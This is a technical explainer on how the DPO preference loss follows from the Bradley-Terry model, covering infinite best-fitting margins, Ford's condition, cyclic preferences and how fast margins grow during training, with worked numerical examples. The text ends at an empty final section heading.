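# The Bradley-Terry model in DPO-style losses and what its convergence means for training

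## The Bradley-Terry model and how the DPO loss follows from it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a response that a judge preferred (the chosen response) and one that the judge turned down (the rejected response). Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO measures this change against a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from the start of training.

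*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. DPO replaces both steps with training on a single loss, the number that training reduces. The developers of Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 all used DPO or a variant, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Lambert adds that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in comparisons, but that leading developers still use DPO-like methods because they are simple.

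The DPO loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The loss keeps falling as the language model separates the preferred response further from the rejected one, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore has no natural end point, and the person running it has to decide what "converged" means.

A language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a response of ordinary length, that sum is a large negative number. For example, a natural log-probability of −100 corresponds to a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They write π(y|x) for the probability it gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability of the same response.

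### Why preferences come in pairs

Comparisons are needed because people can't score every response reliably. Raters use scales differently, so one person's 3 is another person's 4. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

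Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings twice, once with ratings from 1 to 5 and once in pairs. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 is perfect), was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. The size of the gap may not carry over to chat responses, but the same people judged the same paintings both times, so differences between judges or paintings can't explain it. The experiment also showed a weakness of pairwise comparisons, which produce a ranking in arbitrary units and don't indicate how good the best painting is.

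However, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, found that side-by-side comparison amplifies small and often unimportant differences, such as tone. It can also produce cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which no set of scores can reproduce.

Judges sometimes rate how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight points, but as Lambert explains, developers usually keep only which response was preferred when they prepare the data for training. The preferred response need not be correct, only better than the other one. Because a preference pair doesn't record the size of the preference, any claim about that size has to come from a statistical model fitted to many pairs.

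### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, independently rediscovering what Ernst Zermelo had worked out for chess tournaments in 1928, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = e^(r_i), and divide top and bottom by e^(r_i). The result is

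P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If three responses A, B and C have scores 3, 1 and 0, then A beats B with probability σ(2) = 0.88, B beats C with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and A beats C with probability σ(3) = 0.95. Adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Doubling the scores doubles the differences, so A would then beat B with probability σ(4) = 0.98. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, but the unit is fixed, because each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same model on a scale where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so a score difference of 2 corresponds to about 347 Elo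 points.

With language models, the score is a function r(x,y) of the prompt and the response, and judges normally compare two responses to the same prompt. The constant added to the scores can therefore differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. The whole derivation of DPO depends on this property.

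*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the sigmoid rather than another S-shaped curve. Each response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the sigmoid, σ. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model of 1927, which replaces σ with the normal distribution's cumulative curve, Φ. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits, so on ordinary data the choice is mostly one of convenience. This is less reassuring for extreme score differences, where ordinary data contain few cases of the lower-scored response winning.

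Annotators also make mistakes unrelated to how close the two responses are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however large the difference in reward. The standard DPO loss has no such cap. When raters who disagree are pooled, the resulting single score implicitly depends on a rule for aggregating their preferences, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and DPO inherits that rule along with the model. Bradley-Terry is therefore best treated as a convenient approximation to how people choose, since it is a poor theory of what they value.

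### Fitting the model is logistic regression

The standard way to fit the scores is maximum likelihood: pick the scores that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Suppose A and B meet ten times and A wins eight. Writing d for the score difference, the log-likelihood is

8 log σ(d) + 2 log(1 − σ(d)).

Setting its derivative to zero gives σ(d) = 0.8, so d = log 4 ≈ 1.39. The fitted probability equals the observed share of wins. If A had won all ten, a larger d would always fit better, so the best d would be infinite. With many items there is no such formula, but Zermelo's iterative algorithm reaches the answer reliably, though often slowly, as *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) notes.

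Flip the sign to get a loss, and each recorded preference contributes

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, r = w·φ, then the quantity inside the sigmoid is w·(φ_chosen − φ_rejected). Fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, with no intercept and with "yes" as every label. Sun and colleagues trace this version back to 1973. A modern reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network but uses the same loss.

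The data is much sparser in reward modelling, which Sun and colleagues contrast with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models. There, 130 models had gone through more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the fitted probability has to match one win out of one rather than, say, eight out of ten. Any limit on the scores therefore has to come from features that different pairs share.

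### Maximising reward with a KL penalty

RLHF uses the fitted reward as a target. Its objective is to find the policy that maximises

average of r(x,y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts from the dataset and over responses that the policy itself produces. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, again over the policy's own responses, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

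Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to the ones the reward model learned from, because the reward model is accurate only for such responses. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF usually optimises this objective with reinforcement learning, because text consists of discrete tokens and one can't simply differentiate through sampling them.

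### From the optimal policy to the loss

DPO avoids reinforcement learning by solving the objective analytically. The algebra requires only the rules for logarithms and one fact about KL divergence, and Lambert goes through it line by line in *Lecture 6*.

Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into the average of r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Divide by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and fold the reward into the logarithm. The task is now to minimise the average of

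log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)) ].

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum fixes that. The sum is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β),

and its name is the partition function. Z(x) depends on the prompt and the reward but not on the policy, so bringing it in shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best policy where it was. What remains is a true KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The optimal policy for reward r is therefore

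π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Put simply, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by e^(r/β), and rescale.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the weights are in the ratio e to 1, and the better response gets a probability of 0.73. With β = 0.1, the ratio is e¹⁰ to 1, and it gets 0.99995. A smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the optimal policy moves further from it.

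For real text nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens. So DPO runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

In the toy example with β = 1, the better response's original reward of 1 is the sum of log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log Z = 0.62. The first term, β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, is the implicit reward. Any policy defines one, even without a trained reward model.

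Nothing so far has involved preferences. The closed-form policy and its inversion hold for any reward function at all, and Bradley-Terry comes in only at the next step. Write y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, and put the expression for the reward into σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards, and the subtraction removes it. The impossible sum is gone:

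P(y_c beats y_r) = σ( β log[π_r(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π_r(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] ).

To get a training loss, Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown optimal policy with the policy under training, π, and take the negative log-likelihood, exactly as in logistic regression. With the log-ratio margin

Δ = log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)],

the loss for one pair is

−log σ(βΔ).

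The training loss is the average of this over the dataset.

That last step uses two properties of the Bradley-Terry model. Its probabilities depend only on score differences, so Z(x) cancels, and its curve is the sigmoid, so the loss is −log σ(βΔ). The Thurstone model also depends only on score differences, so Z(x) would cancel there too, but the loss would be −log Φ(βΔ). Other losses on the same margin also exist. The cancellation is therefore fairly robust, but the loss's behavior at large margins follows from choosing the sigmoid.

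Under mild assumptions, writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that every reward function is then equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π_ref), meaning that the two differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

The derivation goes from an optimal policy to preference probabilities, whereas training has to recover the policy from recorded preferences. This works only if the data determine those probabilities. A single label can't, because it records only that the chosen response won and would be the same whether the true probability of that outcome was 0.6 or 0.99.

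### The gradient and its parts

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient shows what an update does. Let u = βΔ. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), and the reference model is fixed, so its terms vanish. For one pair,

gradient of the loss = −β × (1 − σ(u)) × [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)].

The bracket contains the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A gradient descent step on the loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor β in front of the bracket scales every update, and β also appears in u, so changing it affects the update in two ways.

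The factor 1 − σ(u), the pair weight, is the probability that the model implicitly gives to the opposite of the recorded preference. The weight is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, at which point the pair hardly affects the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor, the language model could degenerate.

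### One pair, from log-probabilities to loss

Suppose the reference model gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −100. After some training, the policy gives the chosen response −98 and the rejected one −118. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 18, so Δ = 2 − (−18) = 20. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the scaled margin is u = 2. The fitted preference probability is σ(2) = 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.127.

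| Quantity | Formula | Possible values | Start of training | This pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio margin | Δ | any number | 0 | 20 |
| Scaled margin | u = βΔ | any number | 0 | 2 |
| Fitted preference probability | σ(u) | between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Pair weight | 1 − σ(u) | between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Loss | −log σ(u) | above 0 | 0.693 | 0.127 |

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of log 2.

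As the margin Δ grows, σ(u) approaches one, but Δ itself has no upper limit. In this pair, the chosen response can add at most 100 to Δ, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero, but the log-probability of the rejected response can fall indefinitely. Doubling Δ to 40 gives u = 4 and σ(u) = 0.982, and no finite margin makes σ(u) exactly one. People often confuse Δ, u and σ(u), and the phrase "the margin approaching one" is usually a sign of this.

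A moderate fitted probability such as 0.88 can correspond to a very large change in the policy. Here, the policy has made the chosen response about 7 times more probable than before and the rejected one about 66 million times less probable. The loss depends only on the difference Δ, so if the chosen response's log-probability had instead dropped to −110 and the rejected one's to −130, Δ would still be 20 and the loss would still be 0.127.

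The reward margin on a training plot is normally u rather than Δ, because the DPO code that Lambert reproduces records the implicit rewards with β already multiplied in. Dividing the margin by β gives Δ, so with β = 0.1, a plotted margin of 2 means the log-probabilities have moved apart by 20.

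## Before training: does the best-fitting margin have a finite value?

The DPO loss on one recorded preference keeps falling as the scaled margin u grows. But a dataset can also contain labels that conflict with that preference, and then the average loss is lowest at some finite margin. Whether the best-fitting margin is finite depends mostly on the labels, so one can often tell before training starts.

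### Many labels for the same pair

Suppose many judges compare the same two responses, and a share p of them prefers the first. As in the earlier example of eight wins in ten, the average loss is lowest when the fitted probability equals the observed share, so σ(u) = p, where u is the scaled margin of the first response over the second. Solving for the margin gives

u = log(p/(1 − p)) and Δ = log(p/(1 − p))/β.

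With p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the best u is 1.39 and the best Δ is 13.9. Raising β to 0.5 leaves the best u unchanged but lowers the best Δ to 2.8.

| Share preferring the first response | Best u | Best Δ at β = 0.1 | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.673 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 0.199 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 0.056 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0 (never reached) |

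When judges disagree, increasing the margin past its best-fitting value raises the loss. If p = 0.8 and training pushes Δ to 40, the average loss is 0.82, higher than the 0.693 at the start of training. The 80% of labels that agree with the model then have a loss near zero, but the other 20% have a loss of about 4 each.

The last row of the table has no finite best margin because every label favors the same response. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that the best margin is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when the preference is certain. A pair with a single label always falls in this row, and a pair with a few labels may too. If each judge independently prefers the first response with probability 0.8, three judges are unanimous 52% of the time and five judges 33% of the time.

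### Ford's condition

A response can also appear in several comparisons, and then the best margins depend on all of them together. In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. published a test for whether the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are finite and unique up to a constant. The test is that, however the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

To see why the scores diverge if the condition fails, suppose one group has won every comparison against the other. Raising all the winning group's scores by the same amount improves the fit to those comparisons and doesn't change the fit within each group, so a larger gap always fits better. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest case as its example, a single item that beats every opponent it meets.

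For instance, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each, then A's best score is infinite because nothing has beaten it. If C then beats A in a fourth comparison, the condition holds and the best scores are finite, with A 0.42 above B and B 0.42 above C. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes the related point that comparisons linking all the items are not enough, because the results also have to go both ways.

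Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn the condition into a procedure that a computer can run. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Then take any two items and see whether the arrows lead from one to the other, directly or through other items:

- If they lead both ways, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
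- If they lead only one way, the fitted probability is exactly 1 for the item they start from.
- If they lead neither way, the data don't determine the probability at all.

The DPO loss never compares responses to different prompts, so it doesn't matter that no arrows connect them. Within a prompt, a pair has a finite best margin only if it lies on a loop of arrows. A loop requires conflicting labels, either because judges disagreed about the same pair or their choices form a cycle.

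Typical preference data have few loops. When each response appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues describe, there are none, because every chosen response has always won and every rejected response has always lost. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if no two pairs share a response and each response has its own parameter, the best margin is infinite for every pair and any β. They argue that this is more realistic than it looks, since real datasets usually have "one (or at most a few)" annotations per pair.

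Collecting more responses per prompt doesn't necessarily make the best-fitting margins finite. If a judge ranks four responses and the developer turns the ranking into six pairs, the higher-ranked response wins every pair, so all six best-fitting margins are infinite.

Statisticians have long had fixes for this. Fang and colleagues list two, a penalty on large scores and a prior distribution that makes them unlikely. For example, adding 0.05u² to the loss on a single label moves the best u from infinity to about 1.63. The standard DPO loss has no such term. The coefficient β comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, but in the DPO loss it only multiplies Δ inside the sigmoid and doesn't penalize large margins. If the best u is infinite, the best Δ = u/β is also infinite.

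### The argument that β stops working

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) bases a four-step objection to DPO on this fact.

1. Suppose judges always prefer one response to another, so that the preference probability is 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of the reward difference must then equal 1, which requires an infinite difference.
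2. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β). With an infinite reward difference, the rejected response gets probability zero, whatever β is.
3. Training uses recorded labels, and a small sample can make a true preference of 0.8 look like a preference of 1.
4. DPO fits the policy directly to those labels. Its optimum therefore gives the rejected response probability zero, although one judge in five would have chosen it.

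The penalty weakens gradually as the judges approach unanimity. Suppose the reference model considers two responses equally likely, and β = 10, a hundred times a common setting. If 99% of judges prefer the first response, the optimal policy still gives the second a probability of 0.39. If all but one in a million prefer the first, the second still has a probability of 0.20. That probability drops to zero only when every judge prefers the first, and then a larger β makes no difference.

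Azar and colleagues tested this on a policy with three possible responses and a separate parameter for each. They trained it for 18,000 steps on three labels that formed a consistent ranking, and repeated each run ten times. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried. The experiment confirms the argument in a setting that meets its assumptions, but it is weak evidence about language models, which don't have a separate parameter for each response. In the same paper, they propose IPO, a loss with a finite best margin.

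With only two possible responses, any probability the rejected one loses goes to the chosen one. With real text, it can go to many other responses instead. Fisch and colleagues show that, with disjoint pairs, a policy minimises the loss as long as it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response more than zero. Such a policy can put almost all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data. The loss permits this because it depends only on the ratio of the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities, as Jiang, Huang and Wei note in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2024). So we can infer from an infinite best margin where that ratio is heading, but not what the model will write.

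### Why a separate reward model suffers less

RLHF avoids this problem in practice, even though it fits its reward model with the same loss on the same labels. Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitted reward models. The best-fitting rewards are infinite, but training never reaches them, partly because developers regularise the reward model. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on a finite reward difference. If the reward model scores two responses 3 points apart and β = 0.1, the optimal Δ is 30, no matter how long reinforcement learning continues. DPO has no separate stage that fixes the target.

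This explanation credits the reward model with something that comes from how people train it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first and second options 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. The first wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, and the third wins it with probability 0.27. Whichever wins, the fully trained reward model assigns the two an infinite difference in reward, and if the third wins, the model ranks an option with a true reward of 0 at the top. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a reward model's loss on held-out data can start to rise after one pass through the training data. A reward model trained for too long also gives the policy a bad target.

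Azar and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In theory, then, the two methods can differ only when the best-fitting margin is infinite. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent any reward and the policy network can represent any policy, which real networks only approximate.

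### Shared parameters, conflicting labels and finite training

The argument is valid, so the question is how well its assumptions describe a real training run.

Ford's condition assumes that every response has its own score. A language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so it can't freely change one pair's margin without affecting others. Whether the best-fitting margins are finite then depends on whether the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters orders every pair correctly. In the linear case, where the score is w·φ, the data are separable if some w makes w·(φ_chosen − φ_rejected) positive for every pair. Doubling such a w doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite w minimizes it. If every nonzero w gives at least one pair a negative margin, the best w is finite.

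For example, in a set of summary comparisons that Fisch and colleagues relabelled with a reward model, the longer summary won 61% of the time. A model whose only input was which summary was longer would fit best by giving the longer one a 0.61 probability of winning, which means u = 0.45 and, at β = 0.1, Δ = 4.5. This best-fitting margin would be finite even though each pair had only one label, because the pairs act as repeated labels for the same feature.

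A language model can use many features besides length. A linear model with at least as many independent features as pairs can order every pair correctly, even if the labels are random. Fisch and colleagues note that policies can have billions of parameters, many more than there are preference pairs. Sharing parameters across pairs therefore weakens the claim that every margin has an infinite optimum mainly for small models, restricted fine-tuning or very large datasets.

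Even when the margins stay finite, the result isn't always good. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), a policy that can't represent the true reward settles on a compromise, weighted by how often each comparison appears in the data. This compromise can reverse some preferences, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors.

Conflicting labels weaken a different assumption, that the recorded preference probability is 1. Jiang and colleagues write that deterministic preferences occur "in most cases". That fairly describes datasets with one label per pair, but a single label doesn't show that judges would be unanimous. If two judges label the same pair in opposite ways, the best margin for that pair is zero, whatever the model's capacity. Conflicts between similar pairs keep the margin finite less reliably, because a small model has to average over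 them but a large model can learn what distinguishes the pairs and fit each label separately.

The argument describes the minimum of the loss, but training stops after a finite number of steps, so no run reaches an infinite margin. Fisch and colleagues say that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but can't change which solution it approaches. For someone who makes one or two passes over the data, the speed may well matter more, which would make β useful. Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a remedy.

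For a large model and single labels, the best-fitting margin is therefore infinite, but this determines only the direction in which training pushes the margins. How far they get depends on the number and size of the updates.

### When no set of scores fits the preferences

So far the Bradley-Terry model has been true, or at least able to fit the labels. Suppose instead that judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. Each pair taken alone would have a best u of 1.39. These add up to 4.16, but score differences around a triangle must add up to zero, so no set of scores can give all three pairs their best u.

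The best fit gives all three responses the same score. In a maximum-likelihood fit, each item's expected number of wins must equal its observed number, a property Butler and Whelan cite. Here each response wins 0.8 of one comparison and 0.2 of the other, for a total of 1 win in 2 comparisons. Equal scores predict the same total, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Every response has wins over both others, so Ford's condition holds and this is the only solution.

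The fitted probability is therefore 0.5 for every pair, and the loss is 0.693, the same as at the start of DPO training. If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, a model that is free to fit these three responses cannot lower the loss by changing these probabilities. Someone watching the loss might conclude that the judges had no preferences, although 80% of them agreed on every pair. A model without the Bradley-Terry restriction could reach a loss of 0.500.

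The same thing happens when each pair among three responses is labelled once and the labels form a cycle. DPO's best policy is then the reference model itself. Azar and colleagues note that the labels can form either a ranking or a cycle, but they tested only the ranking. If each label were a coin toss, the labels would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that pooling people's preferences can produce a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If one person ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

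Preferences can also violate the model without forming a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.8. Under the model, the first two preferences imply odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of 0.94. The best fit gives 0.73 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.87 for A over C. Every margin is finite and the ranking is right, but none of the three fitted probabilities equals 0.8.

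Wills and colleagues measure such violations with triangle-curl, the average squared sum of the log-odds around a triangle of responses. It is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. They show that a larger network can remove the error from limited capacity, but not the error from triangle-curl. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar found the same pattern in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), using a simulation with 16 items. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 0.028 when the data followed the model and 0.066 when they didn't. In both cases the learned scores approached the best available Bradley-Terry fit.

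When the model is false, the best fit also depends on how often the judges compared each pair. In the 0.8 cycle, if the judges compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores put A first, C 0.57 below A, and B another 0.57 below C. C ranks above B although 80% of judges prefer B to C. If B and C had been the pair compared most often, B would have come first.

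Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when developers use each new policy to generate the next round of comparisons. They find that cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate from round to round if the updates are aggressive and most of the new data come from the current policy. They mainly analyse IPO but report similar behaviour for DPO.

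These problems are hard to check for in an ordinary dataset. With only one pair per prompt, a cycle can't appear within any prompt. There could still be a cycle between kinds of response, for example if judges prefer brief answers to friendly ones, friendly to thorough, and thorough to brief. Pukdee and colleagues suggest looking at how the pairs were made. If the chosen and rejected responses come from two separate sources, drawn independently for each prompt, the Bradley-Terry model holds automatically. The score of a response is then the log of the ratio between how often it appears as chosen and how often it appears as rejected. A response that the first source produces with probability 0.02 and the second with probability 0.005 has a score of log 4 = 1.39, and one that only the first source produces has an infinite score. They warn that the model is more doubtful when someone writes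 the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a richer model that can represent cycles by giving each response a vector instead of a single score. This removes the restriction on triangles, but the best margin for a pair with one label is still infinite, because the pair's preference is 1 and the proof by Wills and colleagues covers any function that assigns a margin to a pair.

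## How fast the margin grows and when the gradient fades

When the model is large and each pair has one label, training pushes every margin towards infinity. The speed depends on the pair weight, 1 − σ(u).

| u | σ(u) | Loss | Pair weight | Δ at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 60 |

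Above about u = 4, the loss and the pair weight are almost equal, and each extra unit of u divides both by about 2.7.

If both responses have 200 tokens, the Δ of 40 at u = 4 comes to 0.2 per token. The policy could reach this Δ by leaving the chosen response's probability unchanged and lowering the probability of each token in the rejected response by an average of 18%. A modest change per token is enough to cut a pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.018.

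### The growth law for one pair

Suppose training repeats a single pair with plain gradient descent, which moves the parameters against the gradient by the learning rate η times the gradient. Let g be the norm of the gradient of Δ, which measures how strongly Δ responds to a change in the parameters. One step then works as follows:

1. The gradient of the loss has norm β(1 − σ(u))g, so the parameters move a distance of ηβ(1 − σ(u))g in the direction that raises Δ fastest.
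2. Δ rises by g times that distance, which is ηβ(1 − σ(u))g².
3. Because u = βΔ, u rises by ηβ²g²(1 − σ(u)).

If g stays constant, so does c = ηβ²g². Treating the steps as continuous time t gives

du/dt = c(1 − σ(u)) = cσ(−u) = c/(1 + e^u).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^u and integrating from u = 0 at t = 0 gives

u + e^u = ct + 1.

For large u the exponential dominates, so u is roughly log(ct), and the loss and the pair weight are both roughly 1/(ct).

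Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives the same law and reports measurements that can be used to estimate its time scale. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model, trained on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, g started at about 250 and the learning rate peaked at 0.0002. With β = 0.1, c would be 0.0002 × 0.01 × 62,500 = 0.125 per step.

| Fitted preference probability | u | ct | Steps if c = 0.125 |
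|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 103 | 820 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 1,005 | 8,000 |

Each further nine costs about ten times as much training.

The constant c contains β squared because β enters once through the gradient and again in the conversion from Δ to u. Early in training, while the pair weight is still near 0.5, reducing β tenfold makes u grow a hundred times more slowly and Δ ten times more slowly. With β = 0.01 in the example above, reaching 0.9 would take about 8,200 steps, most of the 9,078 steps in Kruzhilov's runs.

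The assumption that g is constant doesn't hold in real training. Kruzhilov's estimate of g rose from about 250 to between 360 and 370 during the first pass through the data, which more than doubles c. Because u grows with the logarithm of ct, doubling c adds only about 0.7 to u when u is large. The learning rate also changes during training, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps takes the place of ηt. Once the learning rate has decayed to zero, u stops growing, whatever value it has reached.

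The law also overestimates the margins of pairs outside the training set. For a run with β = 0.075, it predicts a u of about 4.5 after one pass through the data. Kruzhilov's held-out pairs had an average Δ of 13.3, so their average u was only 1.0. One likely reason is that a step raises the margins of the pairs in its own batch more than those of other pairs. The change in one pair's margin is a sum over all the pairs in the batch, and each contributes in proportion to its pair weight and to how well its gradient lines up with the first pair's. The law therefore predicts the shape of the growth better than its size.

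### Logistic regression on separable data

The same logarithm appears in a theorem about whole datasets. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression on separable data. Their result covers Bradley-Terry models with linear scores, where u = w·x for a weight vector w and a pair's feature difference x. After t steps of gradient descent,

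w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

and for almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a score difference of at least 1. Its direction is called the maximum-margin direction, where "margin" has a geometric meaning: the smallest score difference of any pair, divided by the length of w. The length of w keeps growing, while its direction settles on that of ŵ.

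For example, suppose three pairs have feature differences (0.5, 1.5), (1.5, 0.5) and (3, 3). Then ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), which gives them score differences of 1, 1 and 3. In the long run, u grows like log t for the first two pairs and like 3 log t for the third, so the weights fall like 1/t for the first two and like 1/t³ for the third. Late in training, only the pairs with the smallest margins still affect the model, and they alone determine its final direction.

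Soudry and colleagues also show that the loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of about a thousand while the error only halves. The model's ranking of new pairs can therefore keep improving long after the training loss is close to zero.

Meanwhile, the loss on held-out data can rise. If w doubles in length, a held-out pair with u = −1 moves to −2 and its loss rises by 0.81, whereas a pair with u = 2 moves to 4 and its loss falls by only 0.11. A few wrongly ordered pairs can therefore raise the average loss despite many correct ones, even though no pair has changed order.

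Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network trained to classify images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, yet the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop, rather than the validation loss or a plateau in the training loss.

### What carries over to deep networks

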